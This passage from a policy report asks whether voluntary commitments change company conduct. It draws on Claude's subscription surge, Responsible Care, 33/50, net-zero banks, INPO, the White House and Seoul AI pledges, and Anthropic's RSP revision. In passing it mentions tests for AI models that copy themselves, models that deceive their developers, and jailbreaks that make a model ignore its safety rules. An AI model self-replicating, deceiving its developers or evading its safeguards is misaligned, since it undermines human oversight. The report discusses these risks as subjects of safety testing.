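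The 75% growth in Indagari's card data seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in March, repeated by PYMNTS in *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*, that paid subscriptions had "more than doubled" this year. The card figure covers about seven more weeks, so it should be higher, if anything. But Anthropic was presumably counting all its subscribers, while Indagari's data covers a sample of Americans. If Claude began the year with 100 subscribers in the United States and 100 abroad, and the first group grew by 75% and the second by 130%, the total would rise from 200 to 405, and both statements would be true. The two figures may also have different starting points. If many people joined during January, growth since 1 January would be larger than growth since the average for the month.

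Neither figure measures the effect of the dispute, because both include growth that came before it. Consumers were already spending record amounts on Claude between January and February, according to the same card data.

Figures on retention are mixed. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* put Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using an app over a given period, at 36%, down about 20 percentage points. ChatGPT's was 25%. If those were monthly rates and stayed constant, Claude would keep 26 of every 100 users after three months and ChatGPT would keep 42. But EMARKETER was writing just after the surge began, so its numbers mostly describe people who joined earlier. By June, Sensor Tower still found that ChatGPT retained new sign-ups better, though the gap was closing. None of these figures measures how many people who joined Claude that weekend were still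 paying in the summer, which would settle the matter.

Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. The June edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, another app-data firm, found that 65.8% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. That fits Zou's finding that few people use Claude as their main assistant.

The same brief reports that Claude's daily US users had risen by 1,100% since January, while ChatGPT's had fallen by 12%. Outside estimates of Claude's growth could be badly off, though, because Apptopia's figures for the size of its US audience differ widely. Its data on people who use both apps imply that Claude had about 6% as many US users as ChatGPT in May, while its data on daily users imply about a third as many in April. Claude's users may open the app much more often than ChatGPT's do, but that may not explain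 such a wide gap.

### Other reasons for the surge

ChatGPT was losing market share well before February. Its share of daily US users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or 2.5 percentage points a month, according to Apptopia's March brief. Apptopia's May brief put the share at 38.1% in April, a loss of about two points a month. If the briefs count the same apps, ChatGPT lost share no faster after the dispute than before it.

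The gains shifted from Google's Gemini to Claude. Gemini roughly doubled its share between August and February and then stayed near 25%, while Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. The dispute may therefore have affected where dissatisfied ChatGPT users went more than it caused their dissatisfaction. Even this is uncertain, because Claude had other advantages.

Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials in early February that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials and stayed in the top ten afterwards. EMARKETER credits the commercials with an 11% rise in daily users. In Lee's data, Claude climbed more than 20 places in the week before it reached number one, which would mean the dispute accounted for more of Claude's rise, though the two accounts may be using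 different charts.

The products were changing too. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories from other assistants, which made switching easier. ChatGPT's advertisements probably gave some people a separate reason to leave, since participants in Zou's study said they would pay to avoid sponsored answers.

Publicity alone can increase downloads of an app that many people have never tried. Gemini had no part in the dispute, yet its US downloads rose by 9% as the news broke, compared with an average daily rise of 2% over the previous month. Some of the people who downloaded it were probably leaving ChatGPT, but others may have done so just because they were reading a lot about chatbots that weekend.

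Politics is the hardest influence to remove. Trump attacked Anthropic by name, and Salon's *Why AI chatbots are getting more political* reports that many liberal or anti-Trump users flocked to Claude. Democratic senator Brian Schatz announced that he had just downloaded it. The United States also went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day uninstalls jumped, so the timing of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon was very bad for its image.

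If people were rewarding Anthropic for defying Trump, a company could earn the same reward without making or keeping any promise about AI. In the Goya study, Liaukonytė and colleagues compared counties by how they voted and found the largest increase in strongly Republican ones. Someone with Indagari's card data could similarly check whether Claude's growth after 27 February was concentrated in Democratic counties. If it was about the same everywhere, partisanship would be a less convincing explanation.

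All these influences would have helped Claude grow, so any estimate of how much of its growth by May came from the dispute is close to guesswork. The jump in uninstalls is easier to attribute, because it came the day after OpenAI announced its deal, and advertising for Claude three weeks earlier would not explain such a sudden change. The refusal very probably brought Claude a burst of new customers, since its downloads and revenue both jumped on the day the news broke.

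### Did the refusal pay?

The fourth premise of the consumer argument is that the gain to the company exceeds the cost of keeping the promise. A rough calculation indicates the possible size of that gain. Estimates of Claude's consumer users in March ranged from 18 million to 30 million, according to PYMNTS, and Fortune (2026) cites Sensor Tower's finding that 13% of them pay, which makes 2.3 to 3.9 million paying customers. If their number had grown by 75% since January, 1 to 1.7 million of them were new. At 20 dollars a month, these new customers would bring in roughly 240 to 400 million dollars a year.

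That is more than the entire Pentagon contract, which was worth at most 200 million dollars. But the calculation assumes that the dispute brought in every new customer since January and that all their payments are profit. If the dispute brought in only a quarter of them, the gain falls to between 60 and 100 million dollars a year, and it might take two or three years to make up for the contract.

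The supply-chain designation cost Anthropic much more. According to Reuters, the company says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result. Anthropic was suing the government and had reason to put the figure high, and Amodei had written in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the vast majority of its customers were unaffected. But if the loss was close to that size, new consumer subscriptions did not cover it.

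Anthropic also refused before it could know how consumers would react, so the surge can't have caused the refusal, though the company may have hoped for something like it. Analysts who spoke to Salon suggested other motives, including Anthropic's founding concern with safety, the wish to attract talented staff and a bet on a future Democratic government. The consumer argument holds only if companies expect a reward and act on it. The dispute may therefore matter most for what other companies learned from it. They saw that customers can respond quickly to a refusal, but also that the government can make refusing very expensive.

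### What customers rewarded

The promise that Anthropic kept was unusually easy to understand. People can have an opinion on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without knowing what a capability threshold is. Customers also didn't have to take Anthropic's word that it had refused, because the Pentagon confirmed the refusal by punishing the company for it. In signalling theory terms, the refusal was a costly and publicly visible signal.

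Even a costly use restriction may win hardly any customers if no public fight draws attention to it. In the February statement, Amodei says that Anthropic had already given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That may well be more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Yet on 28 January, Claude ranked 124th in the US App Store.

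American users also had a selfish reason to support the refusal, because they could be targets of mass surveillance themselves. Limits on autonomous weapons mostly protect soldiers and foreign civilians, which makes them more like a promise about catastrophic risk. The app and card data can't show whether customers cared more about the limit on surveillance or the one on weapons. If it was surveillance, the surge is weak evidence about whether people will pay for the safety of strangers.

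In the same weeks as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped what Salon calls a supposed core commitment not to release a model it couldn't control. If customers followed such promises closely, some should have left. No one has linked any loss in the app or card figures to the change, and Claude's downloads, daily users and revenue all rose in the following days. Salon says the dispute largely overshadowed the revision.

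Customers who had just heard that Anthropic kept its word on military use showed no sign of punishing it for loosening a promise about its most dangerous models. But such a large gain could hide a small loss, so we can't conclude from the figures that nobody cared.

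## Whether voluntary programmes changed conduct in chemicals and banking

Anthropic loosened a promise about its most dangerous models and did not visibly lose customers. Companies might still keep such promises for other reasons, so the fifth premise of the consumer argument, that a commitment changes what a company does, needs a separate test. Outsiders can rarely measure this in AI, but they can in the American chemical industry, where plants must report the toxic chemicals they release, and in European banking, where banks must report nearly all their loans to companies. Researchers have used both sets of records to compare companies that made voluntary promises with those that did not.

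### A code with no penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company suffered for the others' failures. The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

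The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One practice required members to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a programme to save office paper could satisfy. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the industry association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so over the code.

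Large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join. Researchers in AI worry about the opposite pattern, in which careful companies may be the keenest to sign. Because Responsible Care's members started out dirtier, a simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the programme look worse than it was, so King and Lenox compared how quickly companies improved.

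### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was small, about a tenth of the ordinary variation in companies' yearly results. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, the estimated gap was larger but no longer statistically significant. This estimate was much less precise because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox regard the evidence that members did worse as weak, but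 are more confident that members did no better.

The study also compared total emissions before and after the code began in 1990. Before then, future members and non-members were cutting their emissions at similar rates, which makes the later comparison more believable. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2.

One explanation is that membership protected companies from pressure. They could point to a respected programme after an accident or in a lawsuit, and campaigners had more trouble telling good members from bad ones. Members could then relax their efforts. But King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve. The code would then have reduced pollution in a way that comparing members with non-members hides. The industry's total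 toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

Comparing rates of improvement doesn't remove every kind of selection. A company that plans to expand a dirty plant might join Responsible Care for protection, and its pollution would rise for reasons unrelated to the code. Economists try to address this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but has no other influence on the outcome.

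A lottery would be ideal. Suppose the association had invited companies at random, half of those invited had joined, and nobody else could. If the invited companies ended up polluting 3% more than the others, the invitation must have caused the difference. Since only half of them joined, the effect of joining would be twice as large:

*effect of joining = difference in pollution ÷ difference in the share that joined = 3% ÷ 0.5 = 6%*

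Companies were not assigned to Responsible Care at random, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used three substitutes for random assignment. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of each plant's sister plants, because a clean plant might be in Responsible Care only because its owner's dirty plants elsewhere made joining attractive. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed, and how common participation was in its part of the industry.

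Among 3,278 plants studied from 1988 to 2001, participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of that decline.

The estimate is only as reliable as its substitutes for random assignment. A company that runs its other plants badly may also run the plant being studied badly, whether or not it has joined Responsible Care. Companies that belonged to the trade association before the code existed may also have been older or larger, with less scope to change. Still, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used different methods from King and Lenox, and neither pair found that Responsible Care made its members cleaner.

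By contrast, participation appears to have reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about 3 per 100 plants a year, according to an instrumental variables analysis of 2,963 plants over the same years. The instrument is the regulatory pressure companies faced over pollution, which could push them to join but should not affect accidents directly.

Matching, a method that compares each participating plant with an outside plant that looks similar in the data, gives a much smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be about 15% of the same starting rate. Matching cannot account for differences that the data don't record, so this estimate would understate the benefit if companies with unusually hazardous plants were more likely to join.

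There is also a reason to doubt the larger figure. Instrumental variables give a fall of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code. That is nearly double the estimated fall in all accidents, which can be right only if other kinds of accident became more common. Both methods indicate that participation reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

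### Who pays for the damage

The same code might reduce accidents but not pollution because accidents do more harm to the company itself. An explosion destroys a company's equipment, stops production, injures its workers and brings lawsuits, while routine pollution mostly harms people who live nearby.

Suppose a safety practice costs a plant 1 million dollars a year and removes a 5% annual chance of an accident that would cost the company 30 million. The practice avoids an average of 1.5 million dollars in losses a year, so a company that learns about it from other members should adopt it without any threat of punishment. But sharing information about a filter won't persuade a profit-seeking company to install it if the filter costs 1 million a year and saves the company only 100,000, even if it prevents 5 million dollars' worth of harm to neighbours.

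This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly, and there are others. Explosions are easier to notice than gradual changes in emissions. After Bhopal, members also had good reason to press one another about accidents, since another disaster would have hurt them all. King and Lenox note that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier. Some of the contrast could also come from the methods, because the two estimates rely on different instruments.

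If the explanation is right, AI companies should keep promises that serve their own interests much more reliably than other promises. A developer has a selfish reason to prevent the theft of model weights that cost it a fortune to build. It has much less reason to spend money on preventing customers from using its model to harm strangers, unless it expects lawsuits or a scandal.

### What auditors added

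In 2005 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring third-party certification. Independent auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. If Responsible Care had failed because nobody checked whether companies complied, certification should have improved their conduct.

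Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

The accident result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Li and colleagues had 10,315 observations, each covering one plant for one year. If about 4 in every 100 plants had an accident each year, as the earlier figures roughly imply, the data would contain some 400 accidents. An even split between members and non-members, before and after certification, would put about 100 in each of the four groups. With so few accidents, a real reduction of a quarter could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

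The emissions result depends partly on whether researchers measure reductions in pounds or percentages. In a preliminary draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions fell by more pounds at certified plants than at other plants, but not by a larger percentage. Plants in Responsible Care emitted about 138,000 pounds a year on average, and other plants about 58,000. If every plant had cut its emissions by 20%, the average reduction would have been 27,600 pounds at Responsible Care plants and 11,600 at the others. Researchers measuring in pounds would have credited certification with the 16,000-pound difference, even though certification had no effect.

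The average effect could also be zero because some plants improved while others got worse. A study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard, cited by King and Lenox, found that in its early years Responsible Care most influenced companies that already had an environmental programme. If the same was true of certification, the audits had the least effect on plants without such a programme, which needed them most.

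One reason the audits didn't do more is that they checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore earn a certificate with modest goals. The auditors were also often checking things that the law already required of every chemical company. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

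Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to certification. The auditors' requirements were modelled on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful comparisons, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which plants certified to that standard reduced their pollution more than other plants did. But plants chose whether to seek certification, and managers who already planned to clean up may have been the most interested. The chemical association's disappointing results are the better test because it required all its members to get certified at once, so certification depended less on any one plant's plans.

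The auditors for the AI accord of September 2026 could therefore approve a company whose models are still dangerous if they confirm only that the company has a process for monitoring them.

### The argument over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched 33/50, a voluntary programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that joined faced no penalty for missing the targets. National releases of these chemicals had halved by 1994, a year early.

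Economists still disagree about whether the programme deserves the credit. Khanna and Damon argued in 1999 that it was effective. Vidovic and Khanna concluded in 2007, and again in 2012, that it was not. (Madhu Khanna co-wrote the 1999 paper and Neha Khanna the other two.) In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues list several later papers that support the programme, including one that Madhu Khanna published in 2012.

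It is hard to work out what companies would have done without the programme. The agency measured progress from 1988, three years before it invited anyone to join. Suppose a company released 100 tons in 1988 and was already cutting its releases by 6 tons a year. By 1995 it would have cut them by 42%, to 58 tons, even if the programme had no effect. Some of the cuts were also compulsory, because two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and the United States was phasing them out under an international treaty.

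### Net-zero banks

Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group founded in 2021 with United Nations backing, promised to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Each bank had to set 2030 targets for the most polluting industries it lent to, publish its progress, and have an outside body validate its targets within four years. The alliance could remove a bank for failing to report, but it had no clear penalty for missing a target.

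*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared 34 European banking groups that joined the voluntary programme with 297 that did not. The members were much larger, with average assets of about 446 billion euros, compared with 30 billion for the others. Mining, which in this study includes coal, oil and gas, made up 1.39% of members' worldwide lending and 0.47% of other banks'. As in the chemical industry, companies more involved in pollution, in this case through their lending, were more likely to join.

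Joining seems to have improved banks' reputations. Members' environmental, social and governance ratings from the research firm MSCI rose by about 0.6 of a notch (one notch is the step from AA to AAA). But this figure doesn't compare members with other banks, whose ratings may have risen too. Better ratings can attract investors, so banks had a reason to join even if their customers didn't care.

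In the version of the paper published by the European Central Bank, Sastry and colleagues report that alliance members' lending to the industries they had targeted fell by about 20% after they joined. But when the researchers accounted for lending by banks outside the alliance, they found no sign that membership had caused the fall.

They used a method called triple differences. It compares how lending to targeted industries changed relative to lending to other industries, first at member banks and then at the rest. Suppose members cut their lending to targeted industries by 20% and to others by 5%, while non-members cut theirs by 18% and 3%. The estimated effect of membership is:

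*(−20 − (−5)) − (−18 − (−3)) = −15 − (−15) = 0*

In their strictest test, Sastry and colleagues compared member and non-member banks that lent to the same company in the same year, which helps separate a bank's reluctance to lend from a company's reluctance to borrow. The estimated effect of membership on lending to targeted industries was +1.2% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +5.1%). Members also became about 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted industry, and they did not charge such companies noticeably higher interest.

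Sastry and colleagues also found no sign that banks pressed polluters to change while continuing to lend to them. Companies whose main bank joined the alliance were no more likely to set a formal climate target. Among 844 borrowers in the EU's carbon market, which requires companies to monitor their emissions, those with a member bank did not cut emissions any faster than the rest.

The two versions of the paper reach the same conclusion but emphasise different results. The abstract of the European Central Bank version says that members reduced credit to targeted industries, while the abstract of the US National Bureau of Economic Research version says that they did not reduce the supply of credit to those industries. Both can be true, because member banks could have lent less to these industries without membership being the cause. The American version adds tests of renewable energy finance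 and of borrowers' actual emissions.

Sastry and colleagues write in their abstract that their estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects". That holds for lending to targeted industries, and for worldwide lending to mining, where they can exclude a fall of more than about 4%. It doesn't hold for loans to renewable power projects, where their estimate with controls for bank size and similar factors is consistent with anything from a fall of 27% to a rise of 62%. Members might have greatly expanded this lending without the study detecting it.

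The study also covers only about two years after most of the banks joined. Its lending data end in 2023, and the first targets were for 2030. Verner said in MIT Sloan's *Banks’ climate pledges don’t add up to change, research finds* that banks still had time to make progress and can change their lending quickly. He also thought they might not try, since "banks can almost write their own report cards".

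### Pledges as a sign of change already under way

Research in poorer countries gives a more favourable picture of banks. *Walking the Talk?* draws on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener practices than other banks, and companies that borrowed from them were more likely to make green investments, partly because environmentally minded companies preferred to borrow from such banks when one was nearby.

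This is consistent with the European results. A bank that already cares about the environment may sign a pledge, attract like-minded borrowers and lend as it would have anyway. The pledge would then give customers accurate information about the bank without changing what the bank does.

Net-zero pledges by companies outside banking show a similar pattern. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) covers 1,972 large companies, of which 70 had a long-term net-zero target in 2019 and 1,236 had one in 2024. It uses difference-in-differences with a matched comparison group and finds no large or immediate fall in emissions. Most estimates point to a small reduction, but none is precise enough to be sure.

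Companies with targets improved some of their more demanding management practices, such as long-term strategy. These improvements often began shortly before the company announced its target, so the announcement cannot have started them, though preparing for it might have. Companies without targets caught up on basic practices. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are part of a gradual change within companies, and are neither empty nor transformative.

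### When keeping a promise became a liability

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed before anyone could check whether its 2030 targets were met. It had nearly 150 members at its peak (AFP, 2025, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*) but began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors (Reuters, 2025, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*). The remaining members voted to end the alliance, and it announced its closure on 3 October 2025. Its guidance on setting targets remains public, and banks may still use it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus*).

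Individual banks have also retreated. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) finds that the 36 large banks it assesses have become less ambitious overall in the past three years and that some have cancelled commitments outright. None of the banks the centre assessed throughout that period set a new target for 2030 this year.

American politicians could punish banks for making promises that the alliance itself had almost no power to enforce. Antitrust law also makes joint pledges harder to enforce. King and Lenox point out that it often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members, and the chemical industry's code had the same weakness.

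### A code with penalties behind it

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the US nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team to inspect each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good practice looks like and what an operator might try to hide.

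INPO grades each plant. It does not publish the grades, but it shows chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the grades when it sets premiums. A badly run plant can therefore cost its owner money long before an accident, even if no customer learns the grade.

INPO can also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

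That judgement lacks the kind of evidence available for chemicals and banks. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies would have learned from the accident in any case. INPO may well have made plants safer, but the size of its effect is unknown.

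The industry also had advantages that few others share. It had only a small number of companies, regulation protected them from much of the competition that can lead companies to cut corners, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers are also few, and a disaster at one could hurt the rest, but they compete fiercely. A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

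| Programme | Sanction | Who bears most of the harm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification: pollution | Expulsion possible but never used | Neighbours | No improvement over non-members, and possibly worse |
| Responsible Care before certification: accidents | Expulsion possible but never used | The company, its workers and neighbours | Fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount |
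| Responsible Care certification, from 2005 | Outside audits of management systems | Same as above | No detectable average effect on emissions or accidents |
| 33/50 | None | Neighbours | Disputed |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Removal for failing to report | People worldwide | No detectable change in lending to targeted industries or in borrowers' emissions |
| Corporate net-zero targets | Usually none | People worldwide | No large early fall in emissions; some better management |
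| INPO | Peer pressure, insurance costs and a regulator | The company, the public and other nuclear operators | Probably safer plants, but no comparison group |

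## Whether AI companies kept their commitments, and what the commitments changed

AI developers have had few of the reporting duties that chemical plants and banks have, so anyone checking their promises relies mostly on documents the companies chose to publish. Those documents are enough to estimate roughly how well companies kept their promises, but they provide much less evidence about whether the promises led companies to do anything they wouldn't have done otherwise.

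### What the White House signatories could document

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. No other company met more than 16. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four.

Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the published abstract and as 53% or 54% in other versions. The scores in their table add up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%. The averages for the eight commitments vary far more:

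| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The average score for weight security is 22.9% with Palantir's points and 16.7% without them. The two figures differ because the table of scores credits Palantir with all three security indicators, while the text lists it among 11 companies that met none. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments either way.

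Overall, companies also did badly on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for all the dangers listed in the commitment, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership counted as evidence of sharing information and could earn a company two of the 30 points, which explains at most 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to test models and write about the tests.

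### What a point means

One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources, authority to act on risks, or both. Google and Inflection earned it because they had made safety assessments part of preparing a product for launch and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe had described an AI ethics team, but Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the team had any power, so Adobe scored zero. Anthropic also scored zero, although it had named faster safety work as a company goal.

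Two researchers scored every indicator separately, then worked with the rest of the group to settle their disagreements. They initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. Two people awarding points at random, each at the final rate of 53%, would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues blame vague commitments for much of the disagreement.

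Scores based on public evidence can make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that keeps its defences secret from thieves gets the same zero as a company with no defences. The low score for weight security therefore shows that outsiders can't confirm companies kept the promise, not that companies broke it.

The scoring can also make a company look better. Anthropic received all four watermarking points automatically because it did not make models that produce sound or pictures. If the four watermarking indicators are left out for every company, the average score falls from 53% to 47%. Companies also kept points when their other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone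 from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

Documents also reveal little about how well a company did the work. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of the model GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that "we basically failed at the process".

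Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting some flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

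Some later disputes were about which releases a promise covered. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's explanation fits the wording of the July 2023 promises, which covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released. Google's is less convincing, because the public could already use the model.

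### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. The frameworks were due in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of those 12 were among the original 16 signatories.

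METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

Not every published framework includes the central Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold. In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Less than a third of the signatories had therefore written the whole promise into their own policies.

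The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit that grades the Seoul signatories, also concluded that companies had fallen short. But according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group found that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had addressed the dangers that safety experts warn about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

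The Seoul commitments seem to have caused some companies to publish safety frameworks. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The deadline is the most obvious explanation for that timing, although companies already knew that European rules were coming. Later changes are harder to attribute to the commitments, because by the end of 2025 both California and the European Union had set out requirements for frameworks.

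### Anthropic's change of February 2026

A company can also keep to its framework by rewriting it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place in time, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes the promise as covering deployment too.

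The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had already loosened parts of the policy in October 2024. A model's ability to replicate itself had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but after the revision it triggered only further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic also extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six. But the revision also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

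Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. The industry-wide steps are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting alone even though all would gain by acting together. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this had not yet happened.

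Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Some of the strictest safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

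Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
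| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless competitor has a comparable model. The original promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that same situation.

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. About once a year, a third party is to check whether the company followed its main procedures. These additions make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing, although the changes to the pause loosen its obligations.

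Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. It had always described the policy as open to revision, and it changed the text publicly, before any model had triggered a pause. But people value a promise to pause because it is supposed to hold even when pausing becomes expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now disregard all AI companies' safety promises. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy in the 13 weeks after that change.

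### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

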